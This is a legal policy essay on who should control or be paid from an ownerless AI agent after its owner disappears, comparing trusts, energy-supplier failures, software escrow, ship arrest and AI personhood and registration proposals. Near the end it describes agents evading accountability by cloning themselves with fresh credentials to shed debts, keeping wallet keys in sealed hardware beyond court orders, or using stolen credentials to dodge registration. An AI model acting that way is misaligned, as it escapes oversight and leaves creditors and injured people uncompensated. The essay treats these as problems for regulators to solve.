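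Beneficiaries can even end an English trust, whatever its terms, if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to all of the property and are unanimous. They can also use this power to change the terms, and a settlor cannot remove it just by forbidding its use. *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications* (Wilde, 2023) sets out this rule, which lawyers draw from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841). In that case, a will left East India Company stock on trust for a boy, with the income to build up until he was 25. At 21, then the age of majority, he asked for all of it and the court agreed.

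The usual explanation is that the property already belongs to the beneficiaries. Wilde doubts this because courts have also let people use the rule when the trust gave them no right to the money. In an 1896 case, a will left £5,000 for planting trees to shelter an estate. The estate's owners preferred cash, and the court let them have it. A customer is in much the same position if finishing their books would cost $240 and they would rather have the money.

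American courts have done more to protect the settlor's wishes. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a father had left money in trust for his son Adelbert, who was to receive $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and sued for everything else. Nobody else had any interest in the money, but the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held him to his father's timetable, partly because he was less likely to spend the money while the trustees had it.

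American statutes now set out when beneficiaries can end a trust early. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent*, they must all agree, and a court must conclude that no material purpose requires the trust to continue. The Maine Legislature's *§411. Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent* lets them override a material purpose if the settlor also consents and the court finds that the change is in their best interests. The settlor's consent would be very hard to get for an ownerless agent.

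The settlor can still give somebody the power to instruct the trustee. *Making Directed Trusts Work* (Morley and Sitkoff, 2018) explains these directed trusts, in which the deed (the document that sets the terms) gives some of a trustee's powers to a "trust director" who is not a trustee. The Uniform Directed Trust Act, a 2017 model law that Morley and Sitkoff helped to draft, imposes a trustee's duties on whoever holds a trustee's powers. The director must therefore act as a trustee in the same position would, while the trustee who carries out the directions is liable only for wilful misconduct. Utah's version (Justia, *75B-3-109. Duty and liability of directed trustee*, 2025) requires the trustee to take reasonable steps to comply, unless doing so would be wilful misconduct.

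Depending on a trust does not by itself make someone its director. A settlor could name a beneficiary as director, but the power would come from the trust deed, and a beneficiary with power over everyone's property would have to use it for the benefit of all the beneficiaries.

### Letting the owner's last instructions stand

An owner who disappears is in some ways like a settlor who has died. On the trust model, the owner's last legitimate instructions to the agent would serve as the terms of the trust. They would bind everyone, including the agent, its customers, the lender and anyone who later made a claim. People who relied on the agent could enforce the instructions but not change them.

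Suppose the bookkeeping agent's standing instructions are to keep each customer's accounts to the end of the year they have paid for, pay suppliers' invoices when due, and repay the loan in monthly instalments. Customers could insist that the agent finish their books, at a total cost of $24,000, but they could not redirect its money, for example by ordering it to refund them ahead of everyone else or to make investments. The lender could insist on its instalments but could not order the agent to drop its customers to save cash.

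The best argument for protecting reliant parties without letting them give orders is that they all relied on the agent's existing purpose when they dealt with it. The customers paid for bookkeeping, and the lender lent to a bookkeeping business. Holding the agent to that purpose gives them roughly what they agreed to, whereas an order from any one of them would change the deal for the others. It also stops the lender from forcing a hasty closure and the other creditors from choosing a bad gamble. *Re-imagining the Express Trust* (2024), a University of Cambridge lecture on the social value of trusts, argues that a trust's goals resist erosion because no single party has full control of the property.

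An agent that accepts no new instructions doesn't have to work out whose email is genuine, and a stranger is less likely to talk it into a payment. If sealed hardware already keeps everyone out, the claimants will get fixed instructions anyway.

The five degrees of say would work out roughly as follows:

| Degree of say | Beneficiaries of a trust | Customers of the bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|
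| To be informed | Usually, subject to a judge's discretion | The wallet balance, the debts and the standing instructions |
| To object | In court, if the trustee breaks the terms | To a payment that the instructions do not allow |
| To veto | Each can refuse to join the others in ending the trust early | Each could refuse to let the others close the service |
| To replace the controller | By asking a court | By asking a court, if there is a controller |
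| To give instructions | No, unless the deed grants the power | No |

Even a sale would not cover the agent's debts, so together the claimants have a claim to everything. Under a rule like the one in *Saunders v Vautier*, the 104 claimants could close the agent and divide the money if they all agreed, so a single customer with $600 at stake could veto the closure. Under a rule like the one in *Claflin*, even unanimous claimants might be unable to close it, since finishing the books looks like a material purpose.

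### Creditors are not beneficiaries

No one meant the agent's creditors and trading partners to be beneficiaries. The grandson's right attaches to the $50,000 itself, so the sister's own creditors cannot take it if she goes bankrupt. The data supplier, which sold data on credit, has a claim for $30,000 but no right to any particular money in the wallet. An owner can hold customers' prepayments on trust, which changes the eventual payout, but this owner mixed them with its other money and probably never considered a trust.

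The owner's instructions also weren't written to protect everybody. They don't mention the injured stranger, so a right to enforce them would do nothing for that person. Carrying them out would leave less money for others. Finishing the books would reduce the wallet to $66,000. After the lender took its $50,000, the host, the supplier and the stranger would share $16,000, against debts of $90,000. If a court instead paid the lender now and divided the rest in proportion to the claims, those three would share $24,000.

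The legal scholar Bridget Crawford offers a partial reply in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026). The classical rule is that every trust needs identifiable beneficiaries who can go to court to enforce it. But the law now allows trusts for pets, cryopreserved remains and various other purposes, and Crawford thinks it most likely allows them for the perpetual upkeep of AI companions. She argues that the rule was always an "enforcement institution", whose function was to ensure that somebody with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. If she is right, a trust does not need beneficiaries as long as somebody else can enforce it. The agent's instructions could then be enforced without treating its customers and suppliers as beneficiaries.

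Trusts that serve a purpose instead of a person already work with enforcers. Under the Arizona Legislature's *14-10409. Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, the trust's terms name the enforcer or, failing that, the court appoints one. The trust's money can go only to its intended use, except for any excess the court identifies, and nobody can enforce the trust for more than 90 years. The Illinois General Assembly's *760 ILCS 3/409* sets the limit at 21 years, after which the remaining property goes where the deed directs or, if it is silent, ordinarily to the settlor or the settlor's heirs. English law is still generally hostile to private purpose trusts, but Scotland adopted a scheme for them in 2024, which Brown and Iwobi (2025) call bold and novel.

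A purpose trust for the bookkeeping agent could set aside the $24,000 needed to finish the books, and an accountants' association, for example, could enforce it. The other $66,000 would stay available to the claimants. This seems better than treating every instruction about the whole wallet as binding, although the other creditors would still pay for finishing the customers' accounts. The owner could set up the trust before disappearing, but otherwise a legislature would have to provide for it.

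Crawford herself is wary of these trusts. She argues that trust law's shift from protecting beneficiaries to honouring settlors' wishes displaces people with rights and concentrates power in trustees, and she wants stricter duties, more oversight, time limits and caps on how much property the trusts can tie up. Her *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (2026) describes a related trend towards "silent" trusts and administration by proxies, which limit what beneficiaries know and how far judges can look into a trust. The trust model depends on informed beneficiaries and judicial scrutiny, so it would suit an agent with confidential instructions poorly.

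### Nobody to sue

An enforcer needs somebody to enforce the terms against. A trustee who misuses trust money must personally repay the loss, which gives beneficiaries a remedy and trustees a reason to behave. An ownerless AI agent has no assets of its own to pay with. Brown (2025) argues that an AI cannot be a trustee because of the duties trustees owe. Other scholars disagree, but even if they are right, a customer with a valid claim against an AI trustee would still need a human or company to pay it.

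Traditionally, a trust doesn't fail for lack of a trustee, because a court will appoint one. A human or corporate trustee could hire an accountant, sell the service and appear in court. But if the wallet key is in sealed hardware, the trustee might have legal title to the $90,000 and be unable to spend it. The host could still cut off the machine, but that wouldn't help customers who want their books finished.

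The builder would therefore have to provide for enforcement in advance. For instance, the code could let a named enforcer block a payment that breaks the instructions or transfer the wallet to a court-appointed trustee. Neither power would let the enforcer choose a new use for the money, so the enforcer could stop a breach without directing the agent.

Cost is also a problem. In *Breakspear*, Mr Justice Briggs described the old assumption that trustees can get a court's directions at modest expense as "simply wrong in modern times". He was worried about the cost even for wealthy families, and it would be far harder to justify in a dispute over $600 of bookkeeping. The enforcer would usually have to act without going to court.

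### Instructions that were never meant to be final

A settlor writes a deed for other people to follow later, whereas the owner of a bookkeeping agent gives instructions from day to day and expects to correct them. Suppose the owner's last instruction before dying was "hold all supplier payments until I've looked at them". If the agent kept following it, the data supplier would never get its $30,000. Another instruction might send any surplus to the owner's personal account, and the agent would keep making those payments after the owner's death while its customers went without.

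In *Claflin*, the court stressed that the father had foreseen everything that happened. An owner who dies without a plan for the agent has foreseen very little, so the case gives weak support to treating the owner's most recent instructions as binding. Instructions that the owner wrote for their own absence deserve much more weight than the latest chat message. Promises to customers also deserve some weight, but their authority comes from the contract, not the instructions.

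Even careful instructions go out of date, as when the tax authority replaces a form or a data supplier closes. Trust law provides for such changes. Under the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Section 410*, a trust ends when no purpose remains or when its purposes become unlawful, impossible or contrary to public policy, and a trustee or beneficiary can start proceedings to modify or end one. A court form from the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2013) also allows for ending a trust without every beneficiary's consent because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate. In each case, people who rely on the trust can ask for a change, but a judge decides.

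Going to court to update a tax form is slow and expensive. Appointing a director would be quicker. The owner could give an accountancy firm power to change how the agent prepares accounts, but not where the money goes. Under the approach that Morley and Sitkoff describe, the firm would owe a trustee's duties for that one power. The agent would then accept some new instructions, though not from its customers or creditors as such. The firm would want a fee, and a successor in case it too disappeared.

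### The Afterlife Delegation Protocol

Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a work of speculative design, imagine somebody who does mean the instructions to be final. Visitors to a website draft a will for an AI agent through a long automated interview. They can revise the will and test how the agent might behave after their death, but nobody has activated one. A technical draft, ERC-10001, sets out the rules in the format of a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain.

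A principal can revise or revoke the will while alive. After the principal dies, anyone can file a claim of the death, backed by a deposit. Registries or human witnesses supply evidence, others have time to challenge the claim, and any authenticated sign of life from the principal defeats it. Once the claim is final, the agent receives the money, and the "core will" of signed instructions, values, permissions and prohibitions can no longer be changed. The agent can still add to its memory and move to a newer AI model, but it must stay within the core will.

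The principal must also agree in advance to how the agent can be ended, for example by several descendants signing together, a court's attestation or a community vote. An agent under this protocol could run without a human owner or heir, unlike one under Hu's other fictional standard, ERC-42424.

The design makes clear which instructions the principal meant to last, but it worsens the problem of stale instructions because nobody can amend them. Hu and Long recall that Franz Kafka trusted Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and we have *The Trial* because Brod refused. An obedient agent would have burned them. They see the discretion of trustees, courts and friends as a safeguard because it let the living adapt a dead person's wishes to new circumstances, and they warn that nobody could reform an unchangeable will that began to harm people. A newer model might also read the same words differently.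 Hu and Long list this among the problems they have deliberately left open, and no agent has yet run under such a will long enough to show how serious it would be.

The common law limits how long the dead can control property. Under the protocol, an agent would spend no more than its treasury earns and could go dormant if money ran short, so it might continue indefinitely. A customer could pay to keep such an agent running, but could not make it stop unless the dead owner had given customers a role in ending it.

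## The case for putting customers' continued service first

If the bookkeeping agent stopped today and the unsecured creditors shared what the lender left, a customer who had paid $600 would get $160 back. The customer would then have to find another bookkeeper, hand over a year of receipts and hope to meet the tax deadline. The lender only wants money, so it would not face these problems.

The argument for putting service first is that customers need a particular job done by a particular date, and an agent that already holds their records can often do it for much less than they paid. On this view, the people to protect are those who would suffer most from a sudden stop, whether or not they are the residual claimants and whatever the owner last told the agent to do. Several branches of law already protect customers on these grounds, although most give them very little say.

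### Moving customers to another supplier

When a British energy supplier fails, the regulator, Ofgem, usually moves its customers to another one, called the supplier of last resort. *Appointment of British Gas Trading Limited as Supplier of Last Resort* (2026) explains how Ofgem did this for Tomato Energy, which had reported severe financial difficulties in October 2025. Ofgem asked other suppliers what terms they would offer, received five submissions and announced on 10 November that it had chosen British Gas. It prefers volunteers but can appoint any licensed supplier without its consent.

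After continuity of supply, Ofgem cared most about money customers had paid in advance. British Gas agreed to honour these credit balances, including refunds still due to people who had already left Tomato. It also offered households a price below the national cap and was willing to absorb more of the cost than any other bidder.

Tomato's customers had no vote on this. Ofgem expected the new supplier to tell them what had happened and how they could switch again. Being informed is the lowest degree of say, but Tomato's customers could also leave easily, unlike the bookkeeping agent's customers.

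The new supplier can recover reasonable extra costs through a levy on gas and electricity network companies, which pass it on to their users. Ofgem says in *Last Resort Supply Payment claims minded-to positions 2025* that the levy keeps suppliers willing to take on these customers and protects the customers' credit balances. The levy can be expensive. A committee of MPs put the cost of 28 supplier failures in the early 2020s at about £2.7 billion, according to Clifton Brown's *PAC concerned that not all of those who need energy bill support*.

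These transfers work largely because the electricity still arrives through the same wires, and the failed supplier only bought it and sent the bills. Nobody else has the bookkeeping agent's records, so a new bookkeeper could not take over in the same way unless the agent kept them in a format other firms could read.

### Running a failed company until someone takes it on

Bulb, an energy supplier with 1.5 million customers, failed in November 2021. Ofgem judged that a last-resort transfer to another supplier was not the best way to protect its customers. At Ofgem's request, the High Court put Bulb into special administration, in which administrators keep a failed company running until they can rescue it or transfer its business. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023), three administrators from the advisory firm Teneo maintained supplies for the 13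 months before the customers moved to Octopus Energy.

Under the *Energy Act 2011*, the administrators' objective is to continue supply at the lowest cost that is reasonably practicable until the administration is no longer necessary. Creditors cannot have the supply cut off to save money, but their interests matter when the administrators choose between rescuing the company whole and transferring its business. For example, the administrators may choose a transfer if it would leave the creditors as a whole better off.

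Customers didn't direct Bulb either. The government department that funded it told Teneo to buy energy a day ahead instead of fixing prices in advance, although Ofgem advised fixing at least some of them. Teneo later estimated that buying a day ahead had saved £240.7 million, but taxpayers would have covered the loss if day-ahead prices had turned out higher than the fixed ones. The department had much the same influence as a private rescue lender that sets a budget.

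The rescue needed an estimated £3.02 billion of public money before repayments. Stone, in *Octopus wraps up Bulb acquisition with £3bn payment to government*, reported that Octopus had since paid the government more than £3 billion and that taxpayers had borne no cost. The BBC's *Octopus to repay £3bn to taxpayers for Bulb rescue* credits lower wholesale prices with cutting the expected bill, so this was partly luck. Fees for Teneo and the advisers it appointed had reached £52.7 million by January 2023, or about £35 per customer. Charging the bookkeeping agent's 100 customers £35 each would raise £3,500, which would not pay an administrator for long.

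Thames Water shows how putting service first can conflict with creditor control. The company supplies about 16 million people and owes more than £20 billion, and its shareholders have abandoned it. More than 100 of its creditors have offered to take it over in return for concessions that include relief from fines. In *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026), MPs on the EFRA Committee urged the government to refuse the offer. They thought the creditors wanted quick returns, and preferred special administration or emergency legislation.

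No water company has entered special administration. According to Eastern Eye's *Andy Burnham wanted to seize Thames Water*, the prime minister shelved the idea of using it for Thames in August because taxpayers might face a £2 billion bill and the government might lose in court. The MPs complained that the rules on poor performance are too vague to rely on, which leaves insolvency as the only credible trigger. Parke, in *Thames Water warns High Court it will ‘most likely’ plunge into administration*, reported in late November that creditors would vote on 17 December on postponing some of the debt by a year, a vote that customers do not have.

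An ownerless agent would at least be easier to identify than a badly run water company. A law could use a time limit, like the 30-day trigger a lender might require, without requiring proof of poor service.

### Someone to speak for patients

American bankruptcy law gives patients a representative while a failing hospital stays open. The provision, reproduced by the American Bankruptcy Institute, requires the court to have a patient care ombudsman appointed within 30 days unless it finds that patients don't need one. The ombudsman, who must have no stake in the case, can interview patients and doctors and must report to the court at least every 60 days, and at once if care is declining significantly.

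The patient care ombudsman can investigate and report problems but cannot veto a decision or run the hospital. The hospital pays for the ombudsman, and many hospitals ask the court to excuse them from having one, as Farrell Fritz's *When Should the Appointment of a Patient Care Ombudsman* (2019) reports.

An ombudsman would suit the bookkeeping agent's customers. An accountant in that role could check ten sets of accounts each month and report any errors. But an ombudsman needs a court to report to and an officeholder whom the court can order to fix them. Without an officeholder, the accountant could do little more than warn the customers.

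### Keeping the software

Business customers often depend on software that another company owns. In 1985 an American appeals court held that a bankrupt technology owner could cancel a licence and leave the customer with only a claim for damages. Congress reversed this result in *Public Law 100-506* (1988), which added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

Under section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, a software customer has a choice if the bankruptcy trustee abandons its licence contract. It can treat the contract as over, or keep the rights it had just before the bankruptcy for as long as the contract lasts. To keep those rights, it must go on paying royalties and give up the right to deduct its own claims from the payments. The trustee must then let the customer use the software, but the customer cannot make the trustee do anything else the contract promised, such as fixing faults.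 Finnegan, an intellectual property law firm, warns that even a customer with the source code may be unable to maintain the program without its maker.

Source-code escrow deals with part of this problem. The maker deposits the code with a neutral third party, who releases it to the customer after an agreed event, such as the maker's insolvency. Section 365(n) protects this arrangement by barring the trustee from interfering with the customer's right to obtain the software from somebody else. According to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, as AI companies fail, escrow is becoming more common for model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned.

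Section 365(n) would probably not help the bookkeeping agent's customers. Baker Donelson thinks the section likely covers a licence to secret model weights but may not cover a contract for access to a service, which is what these customers bought. The section also applies only in a bankruptcy case, and nobody has opened one.

Step-in rights go further. A hospital's contract with a catering company might let the hospital take over the kitchens if the company fails badly, run them at the company's expense, and hand them back once the problem is solved. Lenders to large construction projects often have a similar right to take over a failing borrower's contract before the client cancels it.

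These rights amount to the fifth degree of say, but they cover only one contract's work and usually last only until the problem is fixed. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) offers a way to apply them to AI agents. It distinguishes an agent's owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down, from its principal, for whom it acts. These can be different people, as when a company operates an agent that acts for a customer. Each bookkeeping customer could therefore instruct the agent about their own accounts without controlling the rest of the business.

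Even this would need a spending limit, because a customer who told the agent to check every receipt five times would be spending everyone else's money. A sensible cap would be the $240 needed to finish that customer's books. No one would yet be responsible for the agent as a whole, and Dias Ferreira argues that every agent needs an identifiable owner who can shut it down.

### Who pays for finishing the books

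Finishing all the books would cost $24,000 and clear $60,000 of claims. The table compares this with stopping now and dividing the money in the wallet, assuming no buyer appears.

| Claimant | Stop now | Finish the books first |
|---|---|---|
| Lender, owed $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Customers, owed $60,000 | $16,000 | Accounts they paid $60,000 for |
| Host, owed $20,000 | $5,333 | $3,556 |
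| Data supplier, owed $30,000 | $8,000 | $5,333 |
| Injured stranger, owed $40,000 | $10,667 | $7,111 |
| Total claims satisfied | $90,000 | $126,000 |

The host, supplier and stranger would receive 17.8% of what they are owed instead of 26.7%, a combined loss of $8,000. The customers would gain $44,000. The lender would still be repaid in full, but its safety margin would fall from $40,000 to $16,000, so a court would want to be confident about the $24,000 estimate.

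The customers' gain depends on what the accounts are worth to them. The value in the table is the price they paid, which is about right if another bookkeeper would charge the same. If the customers no longer needed accounts, perhaps because several had closed their businesses, finishing the work could waste money. The accounts need to be worth at least $24,000 to the customers as a group to justify the cost.

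The $8,000 loss is $80 per customer, which is the cost of finishing one customer's books minus the $160 in cash that customer would otherwise receive. Each customer could therefore choose either to take the $160 or to give it up and pay another $80 for finished accounts. The other creditors would then receive the same amount as if the agent had stopped.

It seems harsh to ask people who have already paid $600 for another $80. The host and the supplier also have a weaker case for compensation than the stranger. They chose to give credit, and they would probably earn something from the extra computing and data the agent bought to finish the work. The stranger never chose to deal with the agent, gains nothing from the accounts and would lose the most, $3,556. Compensating only the stranger would cost each customer about $36, which looks like the least that fairness requires.

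A sale of the agent or a levy on the agent industry could also cover the loss. If keeping the agent open led to a sale for $30,000, the price would exceed the whole cost of finishing the books. With a levy, as in the energy industry, customers would have less reason to check an agent before paying it in advance.

### Moxie and the working copy

Customers of a failed software business can sometimes keep their service without having any control. Moxie was a small robot that talked with children to help them develop social and emotional skills. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* explains that its conversations depended on a large language model in the cloud. When Moxie's maker, Embodied, announced in late 2024 that it was closing for lack of money, families learned that the robot would soon stop talking, and some posted videos of their goodbyes.

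Some of Embodied's former technical staff then began work on OpenMoxie, a server program that owners could run on their own computers. The company also planned to publish all the source code, according to OSnews' *The Moxie child support robot gets new lease on life*. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* reported that OpenMoxie would handle the robot's basic functions and let others develop new ones. Owners first had to install an urgent update.

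A failed software company can give each customer something close to a copy of its service, which a failed gym cannot do for its members. When Embodied, the maker of the Moxie robot, offered owners software to keep their robots working, they didn't have to agree on how to run the company, and a family that had lost interest could ignore the offer.

A bookkeeping customer could likewise receive a copy of the agent's program and their own records. Suppose it cost the customer $240 to have the copy finish the accounts, the same as it would cost the original. After receiving $160 from the wallet, the customer would be $80 out of pocket. This is the same result as the $80 payment, but nobody has to collect it. The records alone might be enough, since another bookkeeper could work from them.

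But Moxie's owners relied on people who knew the software and could still send out an update. An ownerless agent has nobody to prepare an update, and if it runs in sealed hardware, nobody else can copy it. So the builder would have to give customers an export command from the start, or deposit the program in escrow and keep the deposit up to date.

### Does a bookkeeping agent deserve this treatment?

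Parliament created special administration for services that people cannot safely go without. Late accounts may lead to a fine, but they don't leave anyone without heating, and most failed companies' customers join the other unsecured creditors. According to Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026), it is still an emerging question whether AI vendors count as utilities or as critical vendors, which a bankrupt business may pay early because it cannot operate without them. Either status would mostly help a bankrupt business keep its AI supplier and would do little for customers whose AI supplier had failed.

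This is a good objection to spending public money or keeping a costly administrator in place for the bookkeeping agent. It is much weaker against exports and escrow, which cost little and which a customer can use without showing that the service is essential. How hard the service is to replace in the time available also seems a better test than its industry. A customer whose tax return is due on Friday depends on the agent far more than one whose return is due in ten months.

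### Other people's data

A complete copy of the bookkeeping agent would contain the accounts of all 100 customers, some of whom may compete with each other. It might also contain the wallet key, which would let any customer with a copy empty the wallet. A safe copy would include the program and only one customer's records, with no key and no authority to sign contracts in the original agent's name.

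Separating the records is harder if the builder trained the model on customers' data, because nobody can simply delete one customer's figures from its weights. The law may also forbid the transfer. In the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, according to Baker Donelson, the court held that state privacy laws still applied to a sale of customers' data. An American bankruptcy trustee generally cannot sell personal information in breach of the company's privacy policy unless a privacy ombudsman is appointed and the court then approves the sale.

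Copies also put the software beyond anyone's control. Embodied's founder, Paolo Pirjanian, had earlier told IEEE Spectrum in *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* that he didn't want people "haphazardly putting content on the robot", because the company was responsible for helping children. OpenMoxie gave owners much of the freedom he had wanted to withhold. A faulty bookkeeping agent would be harder to correct if it had 100 independent copies, though each copy would at least have an owner to answer for it.

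### When customers want different things

Customers may want different things from the agent. One may need accounts by Friday, another may prefer a refund, and a third may want the agent to adopt a new accounting method that would disrupt everyone else's records. If the $24,000 estimate proved too low, finishing the first 60 sets of books might leave no money for the other 40.

Giving each customer a separate copy of the agent settles many of these disagreements, because each can decide how their own copy runs. Copies don't help when the service's value comes from customers sharing it. Suppose an ownerless agent ran an online marketplace that matched plumbers with households. Private copies would be useless, since each would have one customer and nobody to match them with. Somebody would have to set fees and settle disputes for everyone, and plumbers would want higher prices than households.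 Customers' need for the service is a good reason to keep the marketplace open, but it isn't a way to choose between customers who disagree. An officeholder with a duty to all of them could make those decisions, and an ombudsman could report complaints.

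## The case for paying claimants from the agent's assets and letting none of them direct it

An officeholder or ombudsman must stay involved for as long as the agent keeps working. A court that arrests a ship has a more limited job. It seizes the ship, sells it, divides the money among the claimants and ends the case. Claimants, such as unpaid fuel suppliers, never direct the ship.

On this view, a court should deal with an ownerless agent in the same way. Paying a claim settles it. Giving a claimant power over the agent would not increase what the claimant is owed, but the claimant could use that power at the other claimants' expense. The data supplier wants its $30,000 and has no good reason to choose which customers the agent serves.

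### How a court arrests a ship

Ships are valuable, can do great damage and can sail away, while their owners may be abroad or hidden behind several companies. Maritime courts therefore let claimants proceed against the ship. The details vary by country, but the procedure usually goes like this:

1. *A claim attaches to the ship.* If a ship hits a pier or its crew go unpaid, the pier's owner or the crew get a claim against the ship itself, known as a maritime lien. Nobody has to register the lien, and it survives a sale of the ship.
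2. *The claimant asks a court for a warrant.* The claimant sets out the claim and normally has to cover the initial cost of looking after the ship.
3. *A court officer arrests the ship.* The ship may not leave. The claimant doesn't take possession of it or give orders to its captain.
4. *The owner can free the ship by putting up security.* A deposit or guarantee takes the ship's place, and the ship sails while the dispute goes on.
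5. *If nobody appears, the court sells the ship.* The claimant still has to prove the claim. A judge can order an earlier sale if the cost of keeping the ship is eating up its value.
6. *The claims move from the ship to the money.* The buyer takes the ship free of its old debts. Other claimants have until a deadline to come forward, and the court pays them in an order that the law fixes in advance. Any surplus waits for the owner.

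American courts treat the ship as the defendant, so a case can finish without anyone identifying the owner. English courts mostly treat arresting a ship as a way to reach whoever would be personally liable, which works less well if nobody knows who that is. A legislature adapting ship arrest to ownerless agents would do better to start from the American version.

Suppose a court could arrest the bookkeeping agent. An officer would take charge of its wallet, program and records, keep it running, and look for a buyer. The clean title in step 6 is essential because nobody would pay $30,000 for a service that came with $200,000 of debts. The court could also require the buyer to finish the customers' books. That would cost the buyer $24,000, who would presumably offer only $6,000 as a result. The table shows the results before court costs, with the unsecured creditors sharing pro rata.

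| Claimant | Stop the agent and share the wallet | Sell for $30,000, free of all claims | Sell for $6,000, and the buyer finishes the books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, owed $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Customers, owed $60,000 | $16,000 | $28,000 | Finished accounts |
| Host, owed $20,000 | $5,333 | $9,333 | $10,222 |
| Data supplier, owed $30,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 | $15,333 |
| Injured stranger, owed $40,000 | $10,667 | $18,667 | $20,444 |

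The host, the supplier and the stranger do best if the buyer finishes the books, even though the sale price is much lower, because finishing them costs $24,000 and the customers' share of a cash payout would be $28,000. A court can therefore protect the customers by making completion of the books a condition of sale, without any customer having to instruct the agent.

This may cost too much. A large ship can be worth tens of millions of dollars, while the bookkeeping agent's wallet and business are worth $120,000 together. If holding and selling the agent cost $30,000 more than dividing the wallet, the unsecured creditors would gain nothing from an ordinary sale.

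### Suing the agent itself

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, applies the law of ships to AI. In its example, an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and harms someone years later. The paper proposes letting the law treat the agent as the defendant, so that a court could seize its working capital or "arrest" its core software.

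Their proposal doesn't depend on the agent being conscious or deserving rights. They regard legal personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties that a society can assign one at a time, so an agent could face lawsuits and penalties without getting a vote or any protection for its own sake. By the same reasoning, a claimant could have a right to the agent's money but no part in running it, although the two usually go together in a company.

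They also consider a simpler rule that every agent must have a human or company that answers for it. They think this would fail because the responsible person can die or hide behind a shell company. Even an identifiable owner may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did.

Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, disagrees about personhood. Her 2026 paper argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. Law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. Personhood alone would give an agent "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation".

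Rajagopalan tests existing law on three kinds of agent: those that one firm builds and deploys, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those for which nobody can identify either. Agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability all fail for agents with no identifiable developer or deployer, because each needs somebody to bear the responsibility. Rajagopalan's alternative has six layers, which draw on the rules for ships, aircraft, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. For the bookkeeping agent, they might work as follows:

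| Layer | What it might mean for the bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|
| Registration | A public register names the person who stands behind the agent |
| Identification | The agent gives its registered identifier to each customer and supplier |
| Verification | An outside body checks that the agent matches its registration |
| Financial responsibility | That person shows enough money or insurance for the harm the agent could do |
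| Lifecycle traceability | Records follow the agent through updates, changes of owner and copying |
| Suspension | An authority can stop the agent |

The two papers differ most over an agent whose registered person has just died. Rajagopalan wants a human to be ultimately responsible for each agent, so an agent without one would presumably be suspended until somebody took over. Leibo and colleagues would accept an agent that answers for itself, provided that it can be penalized.

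Legal personhood matters less to the bookkeeping agent's claimants than it might seem. Maritime claimants get paid because the ship is worth something and an officer can board it, whether or not the law regards it as a person. If the agent were a legal person, the injured stranger would know whom to sue, but could win and still collect nothing.

### What a court can reach

A ship eventually has to enter a port, where a court can seize it, but an agent's money may never have to come within a court's reach. Whether a court can seize the money depends on who else can move it. A bank will normally obey a freezing order, as will a cryptocurrency exchange that holds coins for its customers and operates where courts can punish it for refusing. The companies that issue the largest dollar-linked tokens can freeze individual addresses. If a relative or lawyer has a copy of the wallet's key, a judge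 can order them to hand it over. But if the only copy is inside sealed hardware, there may be nobody who can carry out a court's order.

Pearson, writing with the economist Tyler Cowen, suggests regulating the agent's suppliers. Even an agent that hides its wealth must buy computing, hardware and energy from people, usually through channels that authorities can monitor. The law could forbid those sellers to deal with unregistered agents. Pearson borrows Rajagopalan's comparison of an unregistered agent to a ship with no flag, "presumptively unlawful", which every law-abiding provider may turn away.

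Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, points out that a rule like this applies only to the firms around the agent, because there is nobody to regulate directly. The US Justice Department used this method from 2013 in Operation Choke Point, when it pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses, and many people have distrusted the method since. Broughel thinks the problem was the choice of targets, not the method, and that an open rule against conduct nobody defends would be legitimate.

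Pearson concedes that agents can escape by using their own hardware, stolen credentials or sellers who ignore the rules, so registration will mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. Broughel replies that the same is true of most regulation, including the identity checks that banks run on customers. That is a fair defence of registration, but Broughel also accepts that fully untethered agents would remain mostly out of reach.

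Cutting off an agent's suppliers puts pressure on it but doesn't get claimants paid. If the computing host obeyed a rule against serving ownerless agents, the bookkeeping agent would stop running with $90,000 in its wallet, and the lender and the other claimants would get nothing.

The builder could avoid this by giving the wallet one extra function. When the wallet received a digitally signed order from a named court, it would send its balance to an account the court controls. The court could take the money but couldn't use the function to change the agent's prices, customers or purpose. Registration rules could require the function, but that wouldn't help with agents already running without it.

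Unlike a ship, an agent can also copy itself. Leibo and colleagues warn that an agent facing a penalty could create a clone with fresh credentials and leave its debts behind, as some business owners do when they close an indebted company and open a near-identical "phoenix" company. They suggest remedies such as permanent records of which agent created which, so that a copy inherits its parent's reputation, and a deposit tied to each identity.

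They also mention that a modern system might let anyone seize a penalised agent's assets without liability. This harsher approach would resemble medieval outlawry, in which a court could declare a person an outlaw and others could then attack them without breaking the law. Ship arrest avoids a race to grab assets, and this would bring it back. The injured stranger would probably lose that race to someone with better software and no claim.

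### Requiring capital or insurance

A court can only share out the assets the agent has. Pearson and Cowen ask whether the law should require untethered agents to hold some minimum amount of capital, as it does with banks. They suggest exploring this but don't recommend it.

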